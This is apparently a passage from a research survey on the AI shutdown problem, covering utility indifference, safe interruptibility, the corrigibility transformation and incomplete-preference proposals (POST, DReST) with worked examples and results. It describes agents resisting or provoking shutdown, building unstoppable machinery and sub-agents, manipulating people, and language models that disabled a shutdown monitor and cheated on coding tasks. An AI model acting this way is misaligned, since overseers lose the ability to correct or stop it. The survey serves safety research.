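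Even when a press is not certain, it can cause problems for an agent that learns from experience. If people press in 99 per cent of 10,000 trials, the agent sees what happens without a press in only 100 of them. If the results of those 100 trials have a standard deviation of 20, their average will typically be off by about 2, close to the error of 2.5 that the earlier example could tolerate. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take 40,000 unpressed trials, or four million trials in all at the same press rate.

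### Errors put in on purpose

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose making the compensation slightly wrong on purpose. They point out that an exactly compensated agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its compensation, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the value of the new reward, for some small ε, and expect the agent to behave as before.

The running example shows how small ε has to be. A robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. It judges age by looks and is right about two thirds of the time, and a human checks 1 per cent of the people it misjudges. If the robot maximizes its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. With exact compensation for the switch from the door to the bar, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

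In the example, a very small error is enough to undo this good behaviour. Giving everyone a wristband raises the robot's expected penalty by only 1/600 per person, and raises its expected reward from drinks by 0.495. If a share ε of the drink reward is left uncancelled, the robot goes back to giving everyone wristbands once 0.495 × ε exceeds 1/600, which means ε above about 0.0034. More frequent human checks would allow a larger ε, because the robot would lose more by cheating.

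Holtman tested a larger deliberate error by multiplying the whole compensation by 0.9. This was meant to make the agent care a little about what happens after a press, so that it would build a second assembly line that could be stopped instead of one that couldn't. The agent built the stoppable line, but it also lobbied twice to delay the press, which came at the end of the eighth step instead of the sixth.

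### Agents that learn while people interrupt them

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied a milder form of the problem. People sometimes override a learning agent's actions, for example by making it stand still for a few steps, and then let it carry on. The agent may learn to avoid the places where this happens.

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning rule. Suppose that a corridor leads to a reward of 10, that people stop the agent in the corridor half the time, in which case it gets nothing, and that a detour is worth 9. Sarsa, a learning method, learns from what actually happens next, so it comes to value the corridor at about 5 and takes the detour. Q-learning values each position by the best action available there, whatever the agent ends up doing, so it still values the corridor at 10 and takes the corridor. According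 to Arbital's summary of the results, standard Q-learning is interruptible, and a simple change to Sarsa makes it interruptible too.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a policy is safely interruptible if the agent, despite being interrupted, eventually learns to act as well as possible for a world with no further interruptions. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions on exploration. The interruptions can eventually become almost constant, but they must leave enough gaps for the agent to keep learning what it would otherwise have done.

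A finite amount of experience is enough when the margin is positive. In the corridor example the margin is 1, so the agent chooses correctly once both estimates are within 0.5 of the truth. If the detour were worth 9.99, the estimates would have to be within 0.005. Frequent interruptions slow learning, because an agent that people stop 99 times out of 100 rarely sees the far end of the corridor. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, calls the guarantee "algorithm-specific and asymptotic" and says it doesn't carry over to deployed agents in general. Orseau and Armstrong's agents can't reason about or modify themselves, so the result doesn't apply to a system that understands it has a shutdown button.

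In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to cover that case and still let the agent learn its values. The agent can freely refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking updates by other means. For each action, the agent gets the reward that a critic predicts the action would earn if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them. The agent considers only the reward for its current choice and gets it before the action takes effect.

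In Soares and colleagues' design, any error in the compensation reaches the agent only when the button is pressed, so the agent can gain by changing the probability of a press. Hudson's design gives the agent a bonus for accepting updates, whether or not one arrives, so the agent gains nothing by provoking one. The bonus still favors accepting when the critic makes errors, because the critic predicts the same value for an action whether the agent accepts or refuses updates. If the direct route to a goal is worth 10 and a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9, a bonus of 0.1 makes them worth 10.1 and 9.1 with updates accepted, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts updates.

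Errors in the critic can still make the agent take the detour. In this example, that happens if the critic misjudges the difference between the direct route and the detour by more than 1. The critic could make such an error if it learned from trials in which shutdowns went through, because the direct route would then look worse than it would be with updates refused. Hudson's training method addresses this by letting accepted updates take effect only some of the time. If the agent can disable the signal without losing anything, the margin is zero again, so Hudson recommends making sure that the agent always loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

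Hudson tested the method on language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With the ordinary goal, three models that could disable the monitor did so 73 per cent of the time on average. With the transformed goal, they did so 1 per cent of the time, though they still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases. The models never calculated a compensation, so the result shows that they can follow such a goal when someone describes it, but doesn't measure how much error the design tolerates.

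The test with a learned critic took place in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to walk through a tile that sometimes triggered a shutdown, but it could first press a button to disable the tile. Agents trained with the transformation usually took the direct route and accepted the shutdown. Agents trained by standard methods almost never did, even when they received extra reward for accepting updates or had no power to refuse them. The test compared training methods, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the critic can be before the agent goes back to pressing the button. Degrading the critic by known amounts and recording when the agent starts doing so would measure that.

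## What an exactly indifferent agent will still do

Even with exact compensation, the agent judges each first action only by v_N(a), the task utility it expects if nobody presses the button. It ignores v_S(a), the shutdown utility it expects after a press, so the smallest difference in v_N(a) decides whether it keeps the button working or breaks it.

Armstrong's original argument depended on that small difference having the right sign. The AI in the detonator example values being blown up as much as defecting successfully. It leaves the explosives alone only because seizing them would make its plan more complicated and so more likely to fail. If seizing them made defection slightly easier, the same reasoning would lead the AI to seize them.

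### Giving up the ability to shut down

Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues shows that the agent will choose an action that is even slightly better for the task (higher v_N), however much worse it is for shutdown (lower v_S). In their example, an agent starting a construction project writes the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the button, but that takes a little programming time, so the agent won't do it, even if U_S assigns a severe penalty to machinery that keeps running.

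Suppose skipping the stop function saves 0.01 of task utility, and U_S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machinery keeps running.

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility if nobody presses, v_N | 100 | 100.01 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses, v_S | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, v_N − v_S | 100 | 1,100.01 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 100.01 |

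The compensation subtracts v_S, so it rises by 1,000 when v_S falls by 1,000. The agent expects to be 0.01 better off with the unstoppable machinery even if somebody presses the button. Making U_S harsher doesn't help, because the compensation grows by the same amount.

The theorem also applies to changes the agent makes to itself. As it adds hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its code, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour. Each change may save only a few seconds of work, and none has to look like resistance, but the button may stop very little of the agent by the time somebody presses it.

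The agent will build stoppable machinery if that is easier. If the standard control software comes with a stop function that takes an hour to remove, the agent leaves it in. Designers could try to make the safe option the easier one everywhere, but an update that made the unstoppable version one second quicker to install than the stoppable one would reverse the agent's choice.

Soares and colleagues consider this failure hard to fix. It arises because building only stoppable machines conflicts with otherwise maximizing U_N, so someone has to decide how much task utility the agent should give up to stay stoppable. Requiring it to give up as much as necessary would be a bad choice, because the agent might then use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

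### Managing the news

An indifferent agent can also have a large incentive to get its own shutdown button pressed. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent is about to see the result of a fair coin toss, which is worth 10 to it if heads and 0 if tails. If it only watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. It could instead build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so v_N, the task utility expected if the button isn't pressed, is 10. On heads the agent gets 10 directly, and on tails the arm presses the button and the compensation brings the agent's utility up to v_N. The agent therefore expects 10 if it builds the arm, and it would give up almost 5 units of task utility to do so.

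The arm raises v_N by changing which outcomes count as unpressed. This is consistent with Theorem 4, under which the agent never gives up v_N to change the press probability. The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news, which philosophers call managing the news.

Longer odds make the incentive stronger. Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble that pays 50 one time in a million and nothing otherwise. If it plans to take the gamble and arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever it loses, it values that plan at 50, even though it will almost certainly be shut down having achieved nothing.

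The agent also has reason to prevent presses that follow good news. If an arm already presses the button on heads, the unpressed cases are all tails, so v_N is 0. Removing the arm raises v_N to 5. Soares and colleagues worry about an agent that expects people to switch it off when it gets news that is very good by its untrusted U_N. That agent would have an incentive to change those people.

### Counterfactual versions and what they cost

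The arm works because the compensation depends on a conditional expectation, the average over the futures in which nobody presses. One remedy is to base the compensation on the situation in which the press actually happens. *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, a post by Nate Soares (So8res, 2014), drew several suggestions of this kind. A commenter called Karl proposed setting the compensation to the most task utility the agent could still have earned after the same observation. After tails that is 0, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. However, the agent still behaves as if a press would leave its goal unchanged, so it has no reason to keep its ability to shut down.

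News management can return if the agent doesn't see the news itself. A commenter on the forum post *Double indifference is better indifference* describes an AI that builds a sub-agent and then goes to sleep. The sub-agent will receive 1 to 10 units of material and can make one paperclip from each, so the AI expects 5.5 paperclips. If the AI instructs the sub-agent to press the button whenever it gets 5 or fewer units, the unpressed cases average 8 paperclips. The compensation raises the pressed cases to 8 as well, so the AI prefers this plan.

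The post's author replied that a press should have a small chance of failing to change the AI's goal, and that the compensation should be based on the cases where it fails. Those cases average 3 paperclips, so the plan is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5, the same as doing nothing. But the AI then plans as though every press will fail, so it will bet at any odds that its goal will never change. For example, it would take a bet that gains 0.01 if its goal stays the same and loses 1,000 if the goal changes.

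Another remedy is to replace the conditional expectation with a counterfactual one, the utility the agent would expect if something outside its control held the button up. In the coin example, the arm would reach for the button after tails and fail to move it, and the coin would still show tails. Building the arm is then worth at most 5, so the agent has no reason to do it.

*Causal indifference* is a design of this type. Before the button's state is known, the agent maximizes the task utility it would get with the button held up plus the shutdown utility it would get with the button held down. In the machinery example, the stoppable version is worth 100 + 0 and the unstoppable one 100.01 − 1,000, so the agent writes the stop function. The stoppable version now wins by a real margin, but its size depends on the relative scale of U_N and U_S. Another commenter on Soares's post, lackofcheese,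 pointed out that the decisions with the most task utility at stake are both the most dangerous and the most likely to outweigh U_S. An AI convinced that it must take over the world to save it might not bother to make its army of sub-agents stoppable. Scaling up U_S would make U_S dominate ordinary decisions, unless it penalized large failures much more than small ones.

Jessica Taylor described two further problems in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). In Taylor's version, a hidden mechanism very occasionally holds the button up or pushes it down, and the AI cares only about what happens in those rare cases. It therefore plans as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether people press it. Suppose people press the button half the time, and someone offers the AI a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if people press the button and it doesn't go down. When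 the mechanism holds the button up, people still press it half the time, so the AI expects to gain 0.5. But the button nearly always goes down when people press it, so the AI nearly always loses 1.

Taylor's other problem is more dangerous. If the button fails, people may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI gives great weight to cases where the button fails, so it has a reason to manipulate people in advance into not using those means. Telling people never to use another method would remove that reason, but Taylor calls this solution brittle and unrealistic.

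In the comments on Soares's post, Armstrong found a way to exploit a counterfactual design even when the agent knows that people will press the button. Someone asks the agent for 1 unit of task utility and promises 2 in return if the button's state is "not pressed". The agent calculates its compensation by imagining the state set to "not pressed", so it expects a net gain of 1 and accepts, then loses 1 because the button is pressed. If the promise depended on whether people physically push the button, the agent would refuse, because imagining a different button state doesn't change what people do. Soares conceded the point. He described a possible fix, in which the agent acts as if nobody else could observe the button's state, as "horribly hacky". The post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues more generally that no agent can robustly satisfy both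 a weak indifference condition and a condition requiring sensible bets.

### Ties and who breaks them

In Carey's games with a detour around the shutdown button, the designers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, and the agent knows this. Without compensation, a faulty agent takes the detour, because people occasionally give the wrong instruction and only the detour reliably avoids shutdown.

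With compensation, the agent's choice depends on whether the detour slightly lowers or raises its expected reward. If the detour lowers it, people can gain 0.9 on average. If the detour raises it, the 5 per cent of games that end in a loss of 50 lower the average by 2.5, more than the other games can offset.

Carey points out that these two cases can also describe an agent deciding whether to keep the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. Read this way, the games are a small version of Theorem 6, in which the agent keeps those parts if it would lose something by removing them and discards them if it would gain something.

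Designers could also set the compensation so that shutting down gives the agent as much utility as taking a detour to avoid the button. But an agent that is exactly indifferent has no single best action, and Carey notes that its choice "will often be undefined".

In a footnote, Carey considers and rejects having the agent break ties by doing what the human wants. Compensation makes shutting down as good as the best alternative whenever the agent can shut down, so the agent would defer to the human in all those situations, and also whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown. Carey thinks this defeats the purpose of giving the agent any autonomy.

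How serious this is depends on how people use the rule. In Carey's games, the human gives an instruction at every step, so an agent that defers at every tie has little left to decide. If people spoke up only to stop the agent, and it carried on when they were silent, it could still do most of its work unsupervised, which would be close to what a shutdown button is for. The rule's greater weakness is that it applies only to exact ties. If the agent values carrying on by even 0.001 more than stopping, the human no longer gets to decide.

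### Obeying an uninformed instruction

In *Human Control*, Carey and Tom Everitt point out that an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown, to avoid creating sub-agents that ignore the button, or to make sure that it receives the correct instruction. The last problem can arise even if the agent would neither resist nor disobey a press, because people who don't know what the agent is doing may never press the button.

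An indifferent chatbot has no reason to flatter users to avoid being switched off. But flattery may also lengthen conversations, so a chatbot trained to keep people talking will flatter users for that reason, which makes them less likely to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt analyze a small model in which the human prefers shutdown half the time and, if the agent doesn't manipulate them, asks for it exactly when they prefer it. Manipulation adds a bonus to the agent's task reward but may stop the human from asking for shutdown when they want it. Any positive bonus makes the indifferent agent manipulate the human. It then obeys whatever instruction it receives, and the human's average payoff is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Causal indifference leads to the same choice, because it too keeps the agent from valuing its influence over the instruction but gives it no reason to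 inform the human.

They also prove that utility indifference is enough under four conditions:

1. Whatever the agent does to maximize its task utility leaves the human vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever it would be better than letting the agent continue.
2. After any such action, the agent and its sub-agents can still shut down.
3. Every instruction has some chance of being given, whatever the agent does.
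4. Shutting down never leaves the human worse off than a neutral outcome.

The first two conditions rule out the manipulation and the unstoppable machinery by assumption. Whether they hold depends on how the task interacts with people and equipment, so exact compensation can't make them true. Causal indifference doesn't need the second condition. It requires only that some obedient course of action exists, because the agent then has its own reason to choose one. It still assumes that the human stays vigilant.

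### Indifference as one part of a design

The best defence of utility indifference is that Armstrong meant it only to keep an AI from disarming the explosives. His 2010 paper doesn't claim that the AI would be loyal or would look after the detonator. Armstrong and O'Rourke present indifference methods as tools that designers can use "individually or in combination", and hope that later work will lead to agents that actively help people correct them. On this view, Theorem 6 shows that a design needs other parts, and the test is whether those parts can work alongside indifference.

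One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods shows what such a part might look like. The concert robot hands out wristbands and is later rewarded for serving people who wear them. Designers can instead base its reward on whether each person would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Handing out extra wristbands then brings it no reward, and it gives them only to people it believes are adults. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method doesn't suit cases where people need actual control over the agent, as with a shutdown button. For those cases they propose tying the reward to events the agent can't influence, such as rare random ID checks by humans.

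A more direct approach is to add a reward to U_N for keeping the button working. An exactly indifferent agent follows v_N, so a reward of 5 would make it write the stop function unless leaving it out saved more than 5. Small savings would no longer be enough to make the agent omit the function, but a more capable agent may find shortcuts worth more than 5, or ways to collect the reward without keeping the button useful. Designers would also be relying on U_N to protect the button, which is supposed to let them correct mistakes in U_N.

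*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* builds the protection into the agent's structure by requiring two expected-utility maximizers to agree on every action. One pursues the goal the AI has before the button is pressed, and the other pursues the goal it has afterwards. The second can therefore veto a plan that would make switching goals impossible, such as building sub-agents that resist shutdown.

Designers could also leave a small share of the compensation unpaid, as Holtman did in the toy factory. If they leave out a share s, the agent's expected utility becomes

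v_N − s × q × (v_N − v_S)

so v_S counts again. In the machinery example, let s be 0.001 and the press probability q be 0.5. The stoppable version is then worth 99.95 and the unstoppable one about 99.46, so the agent writes the stop function. The same term gives it a reason to resist a press, but a weak one: if it can lower q from 0.5 to 0.1, it will do so only if interfering loses it less than about 0.04. With s = 0.1, the limit is about 4.

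This compromise works because the agent loses much more in U_S from unstoppable machinery than it gains in U_N. It weakens if a properly built system may also fail to stop. If the stop function has a one-in-ten chance of failing, v_S for the stoppable version falls from 0 to −100, which doubles both the difference between v_N and v_S and the agent's motive to prevent the press.

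## Indifference that a small improvement breaks, and a lack of preference that survives it

A utility-indifferent agent values shutdown and continued operation equally, so any difference that the compensation fails to cover makes it prefer one to the other. Another kind of design doesn't need the two utilities to match, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without finding them equally good.

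### The sweetening test

Suppose Ann finds two job offers equally good. Ben can't choose between them because one pays more, the other is more interesting, and he has no settled way of trading pay against interest. One employer then adds £10 a year. Ann takes the improved offer, but Ben still can't choose.

Decision theorists call the extra £10 a sweetening, and Thornley calls Ben's condition a preferential gap. An agent has complete preferences if it has no such gaps, so that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Every expected-utility maximizer has complete preferences, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

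Researchers who apply these ideas to AI usually define preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them by chance. Ann and Ben might both toss a coin over the original offers, but a small improvement to one offer would distinguish them. A gap also has a width, so although £10 doesn't settle the matter for Ben, £50,000 might.

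### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems show how much depends on completeness. They use nine premises between them, and a "lottery" here is any option with uncertain results.

| Premise | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
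| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and values its present actions accordingly | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good results makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher probability of the result it prefers | 1 |
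| Completeness | It has no preferential gaps | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Two histories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time are equally good | 3 |
| Patience | It will sometimes accept less now for more later | 3 |

The First Theorem generalizes the tampering argument: an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The theorem does not establish how often a useful agent has such a preference.

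The proof of the Second Theorem uses the sweetening test. If the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent, because Completeness rules out a preferential gap. The agent prefers any improved version of X, however small the improvement, to the original. Since it considers the original exactly as good as Y, Transitivity implies that it also prefers the improved X to Y.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer within lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it can't also be indifferent between that short life and a long one with 3. It can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it can lack a preference in at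 most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more it prefers one length of life, and by the First Theorem it will try to bring that length about.

According to the Third Theorem, a more patient agent will give up more to influence whether it is shut down, so the losses from tampering may not deter it. A useful fact-finder should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after an idle day. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 facts today and shutting down, so it will sacrifice 50 facts to stay on.

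Since the theorems are valid, a safe agent has to break at least one premise, and Thornley considers them in turn. An agent that broke Backward Induction wouldn't think one step ahead. Better Chances seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. An impatient agent would give up less to influence the button but would also be less useful. Utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence, because the value of a given shutdown changes to match what the agent would lose. Thornley found no premise that designers could clearly drop with good results, but named Completeness as one to investigate.

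### Indifference and sensible bets

An agent that stays indifferent to the button also has trouble with what *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* calls "sane pure bets".

Suppose the agent values its future at 100 whether or not people press the button, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they will. Someone offers it a bet that adds 2 to that value if nobody presses and subtracts 10 if somebody does. The bet doesn't affect whether anyone presses. The agent expects to gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so a sensible agent accepts. Its future is then worth 102 without a press and 90 with one, and it would give up as much as 1.2 to rule out a press.

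Ordinary work involves many such bets. A company that signs a ten-year lease is betting that it will stay in business that long, and an agent that buys materials for a long project is betting that nobody will stop it. The agent could stay indifferent by ignoring the 10 it would lose, but then it would also accept terrible bets, like those Taylor and Armstrong described for counterfactual designs.

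### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is one possible history of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, which has two parts:

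1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Between two lives of the same length, short or long, the fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4. But it would choose at random between a short life with 1 fact and a long one with 5, even if the long life offered 500. A big enough raise would give Ben a preference, whereas a POST agent must have no preference between lives of different lengths, however much one of them improves.

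POST is a rule for choosing between outcomes that are certain, and an agent in the real world never faces such choices. The rest of the argument extends POST to uncertain choices. Cullen, Garland and colleagues set out the result in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), and in outline the argument has four steps.

1. Three fairly weak conditions extend POST to lotteries. The agent now has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same set of lengths.
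2. A further condition is that an agent with no preference between several results won't pay to make one of them more likely. If you would be happy with any seat in a theatre, you don't tip the usher to improve your chances of getting one in particular.
3. Together these imply Neutrality: the agent never pays to move probability from one trajectory length to another.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time or resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. If so, resisting means paying to move probability between lengths, and a neutral agent won't do it.

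For example, an agent might want only paperclips because nobody managed to give it good goals. It can allow a shutdown or resist, using effort that could have made one more paperclip.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown at step 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of shutdown at step 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 3 | 3 | 2 |
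| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip whether shutdown comes at step 2 or step 3, so the neutral agent allows it.

Neutrality alone doesn't settle cases in which one option is better at some lengths and worse at others. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, does. If u(X | l) is the utility of lottery X given that the trajectory has length l, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

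sum over l of u(X | l) > sum over l of u(Y | l)

The scores don't include the probabilities of the lengths. In the table, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting it scores 0 + 2 = 2. The proof uses Neutrality, Transitivity and a weak condition on mixtures of equally good lotteries. It also assumes that training has fixed how the agent weighs a gain at one length against a gain at another. Cullen and colleagues say that such agents act like expected-utility maximizers that are certain they cannot affect the probability of shutdown at each step.

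The difficulty about bets returns here. Suppose a neutral agent gives equal weight to a short life and a long one, although the long one is 99 per cent likely. It will accept a bet that wins 2 if its life is short and loses 1 if it is long, and so lose 0.97 on average. Designers can choose the scales so that the weights match the probabilities they expect, say 1 to 99. The agent then bets sensibly until the real risk of shutdown changes. If people become suspicious and the risk rises to 50 per cent, the agent will still plan as if the risk were 1 per cent.

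### Random resistance and money pumps

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent can choose randomly between short and long trajectories without resisting shutdown at random. Once deployed, the agent doesn't choose between trajectories, because whether or not it resists, it might last one more step, or two, or a thousand. Every option therefore gives some probability to every length, and a neutral agent has firm preferences between such options. It chooses randomly only in training, where it can be certain how long each option will last.

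The other familiar worry is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the agent has a short life with 5 facts. It is offered a long life with 3 facts in exchange, and then a short life with 4 facts in exchange for that. The agent lacks a preference at each exchange, so if it decides each one by tossing a coin, it has a one in four chance of ending up with 4 facts when it could have kept 5. An agent that noticed this might protect itself by filling the gaps in its preferences, and then it would care about when shutdown comes.

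The reply is that the agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and follow a plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Here the plan would be never to accept a short life worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect present choices, but an engineer only needs a system that can do so, and designers can train it to. Small errors also do limited damage here. An agent that forgets its plan once in a hundred trades loses a fact now and then. The danger is that it responds to those losses by completing its preferences.

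### How exact POST has to be

POST removes one exact requirement, that the agent value long and short trajectories equally. An agent that chooses the long trajectory 56 per cent of the time still chooses by chance, so it still lacks a preference in the sense the proof uses. The odds can be uneven and can differ from one pair to another. The lottery win from Soares and colleagues doesn't cause trouble either, because making the longer trajectory better doesn't create a preference for it.

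But training may leave an agent that is only nearly neutral. Suppose it scores each option by combining 99 per cent of a neutral agent's value with 1 per cent of an ordinary maximizer's. Resisting costs it k whatever length its life turns out to have, and moves probability d from the short life to the long one. The long life is worth G more than the short one. With ε for the ordinary share, here 0.01, subtracting the two scores gives

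resist − allow = ε × d × G − k

so the agent will pay anything up to ε × d × G to avoid shutdown. In the table below d is 0.8, as in the paperclip example.

| Extra value of the long life, G | Most an ordinary maximizer would pay | Most the 99 per cent neutral agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 80 |

In the paperclip example G is 2 and resisting uses up 1 paperclip, so the agent resists only if the ordinary share exceeds 62.5 per cent. If G is 10,000 instead, an ordinary share of 1 per cent is enough to make the agent give up 80 paperclips to resist. The limit has the same form as the one for utility indifference, where an agent resists once the compensation error exceeds k/d, but with ε × G in place of the error.

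A leaning could also be a fixed bonus for the longer life. The agent would then give up at most the bonus times d, however much was at stake, which is much safer. So it matters which kind of leaning training produces, and we can't tell which kind an agent has from its choosing at odds of 56 to 44.

Other premises vary in how much approximation they tolerate. Neutrality requires every option to give each length a nonzero probability, even if it is only one in a billion. A program that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero could treat "resist" as an option that rules out immediate shutdown. It would then lack a preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, and choose between them at random, which the argument was meant to exclude.

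The opposite problem is that, under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent's estimate of what it would achieve in a long life that has a one-in-a-million chance matters as much as its estimate for the length it expects. If it wrongly thinks resisting shutdown would gain it 2 in the unlikely case and lose it 1 in the likely one, it resists.

An agent could reach such an estimate by sound reasoning. If it takes surviving after resisting as a sign that it is powerful, it might expect 10 paperclips after doing so. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Defenders of POST reply that surviving without resisting is also a good sign, because it suggests that people will let the agent get on with its work. They add that surviving after a tiny effort would be a stronger sign of power than surviving after a large one, so the agent should put almost nothing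 into resisting and will almost certainly fail. People can also make resistance take more resources, and training the agent to be averse to resisting would help even if the aversion were patchy. These answers make successful resistance unlikely, but they depend on the agent's estimates.

The problem of managing the news also returns. In one example, a coin toss will decide whether the agent can earn an extra 3 by lasting until step 4. If the coin lands in the agent's favor, people will probably switch the agent off at step 3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands that way.

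| | No robot | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news, shutdown at step 4, total 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good news, shutdown at step 3, total 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good news, shutdown at step 4, total 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Shutdown at step 3 is worth 2 either way. Among the cases that last until step 4, the average is 2.5 without the robot and 3.33 with it, so even a perfectly neutral agent has a reason to build the robot. With equal weights on the two lengths, the agent builds it if doing so loses less than about 0.42 in value. Once the coin has landed, the agent no longer has a reason to resist, so it has to bind itself in advance. The way of doing so that loses the least value will probably be one that people can see. The protection against this failure is again that building the robot loses value, and the loss has to be large enough.

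Sub-agents are a weak point, as they were for utility indifference. In a comment on a later version of the study, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an author concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about sub-agents, because the agent will create them if doing so is good enough at every length. The author adds that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent won't spend resources to hide what it is doing.

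### Training agents to choose by chance

Ordinary training pushes an agent towards one best action, so POST needs an unusual reward. Thornley and colleagues use one called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and earns less for choosing a trajectory length it has often chosen before. It can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then play as well as possible for that length.

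For each coin of value c, the agent receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

In this formula, i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths (not the cost of resisting), and m is the most coins it could collect at this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, then after ten long runs in a row the multiplier is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, for another long run and 0.9⁻⁵, or 1.69, for a short one. Dividing by m stops the agent from favouring the long run because it has more coins. In large environments nobody can calculate m exactly, but Cullen and colleagues note that a rough value is enough to keep the choice random.

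Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximizes this reward is as neutral and as useful as possible. This doesn't always hold for long series. If the agent neglects one length, the multiplier for that length keeps growing, so the agent can gain by deliberately neglecting it a little. With λ = 0.8 and 32 runs, an agent that splits its choices 70 to 30 earns about 2 per cent more on average than one that splits them evenly. With λ = 0.9, the even split earns about 7 per cent more. The error matters little for POST, which requires only that the agent choose between lengths by chance.

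Two scores measure the results. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of unpredictability. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The Usefulness score is the share of available coins the agent collects, counting only those it could have reached in the length it chose. An agent that takes the best coin in a short run gets the full score, even if a longer run would have brought in more.

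Thornley and colleagues began with very simple agents that learned by updating a table of action probabilities. The agents moved around small grids containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They learned to be both useful and neutral, and they did not need many more runs to learn to collect coins well than agents with an ordinary reward did.

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. In the table, "default" agents are those trained with an ordinary reward.

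| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

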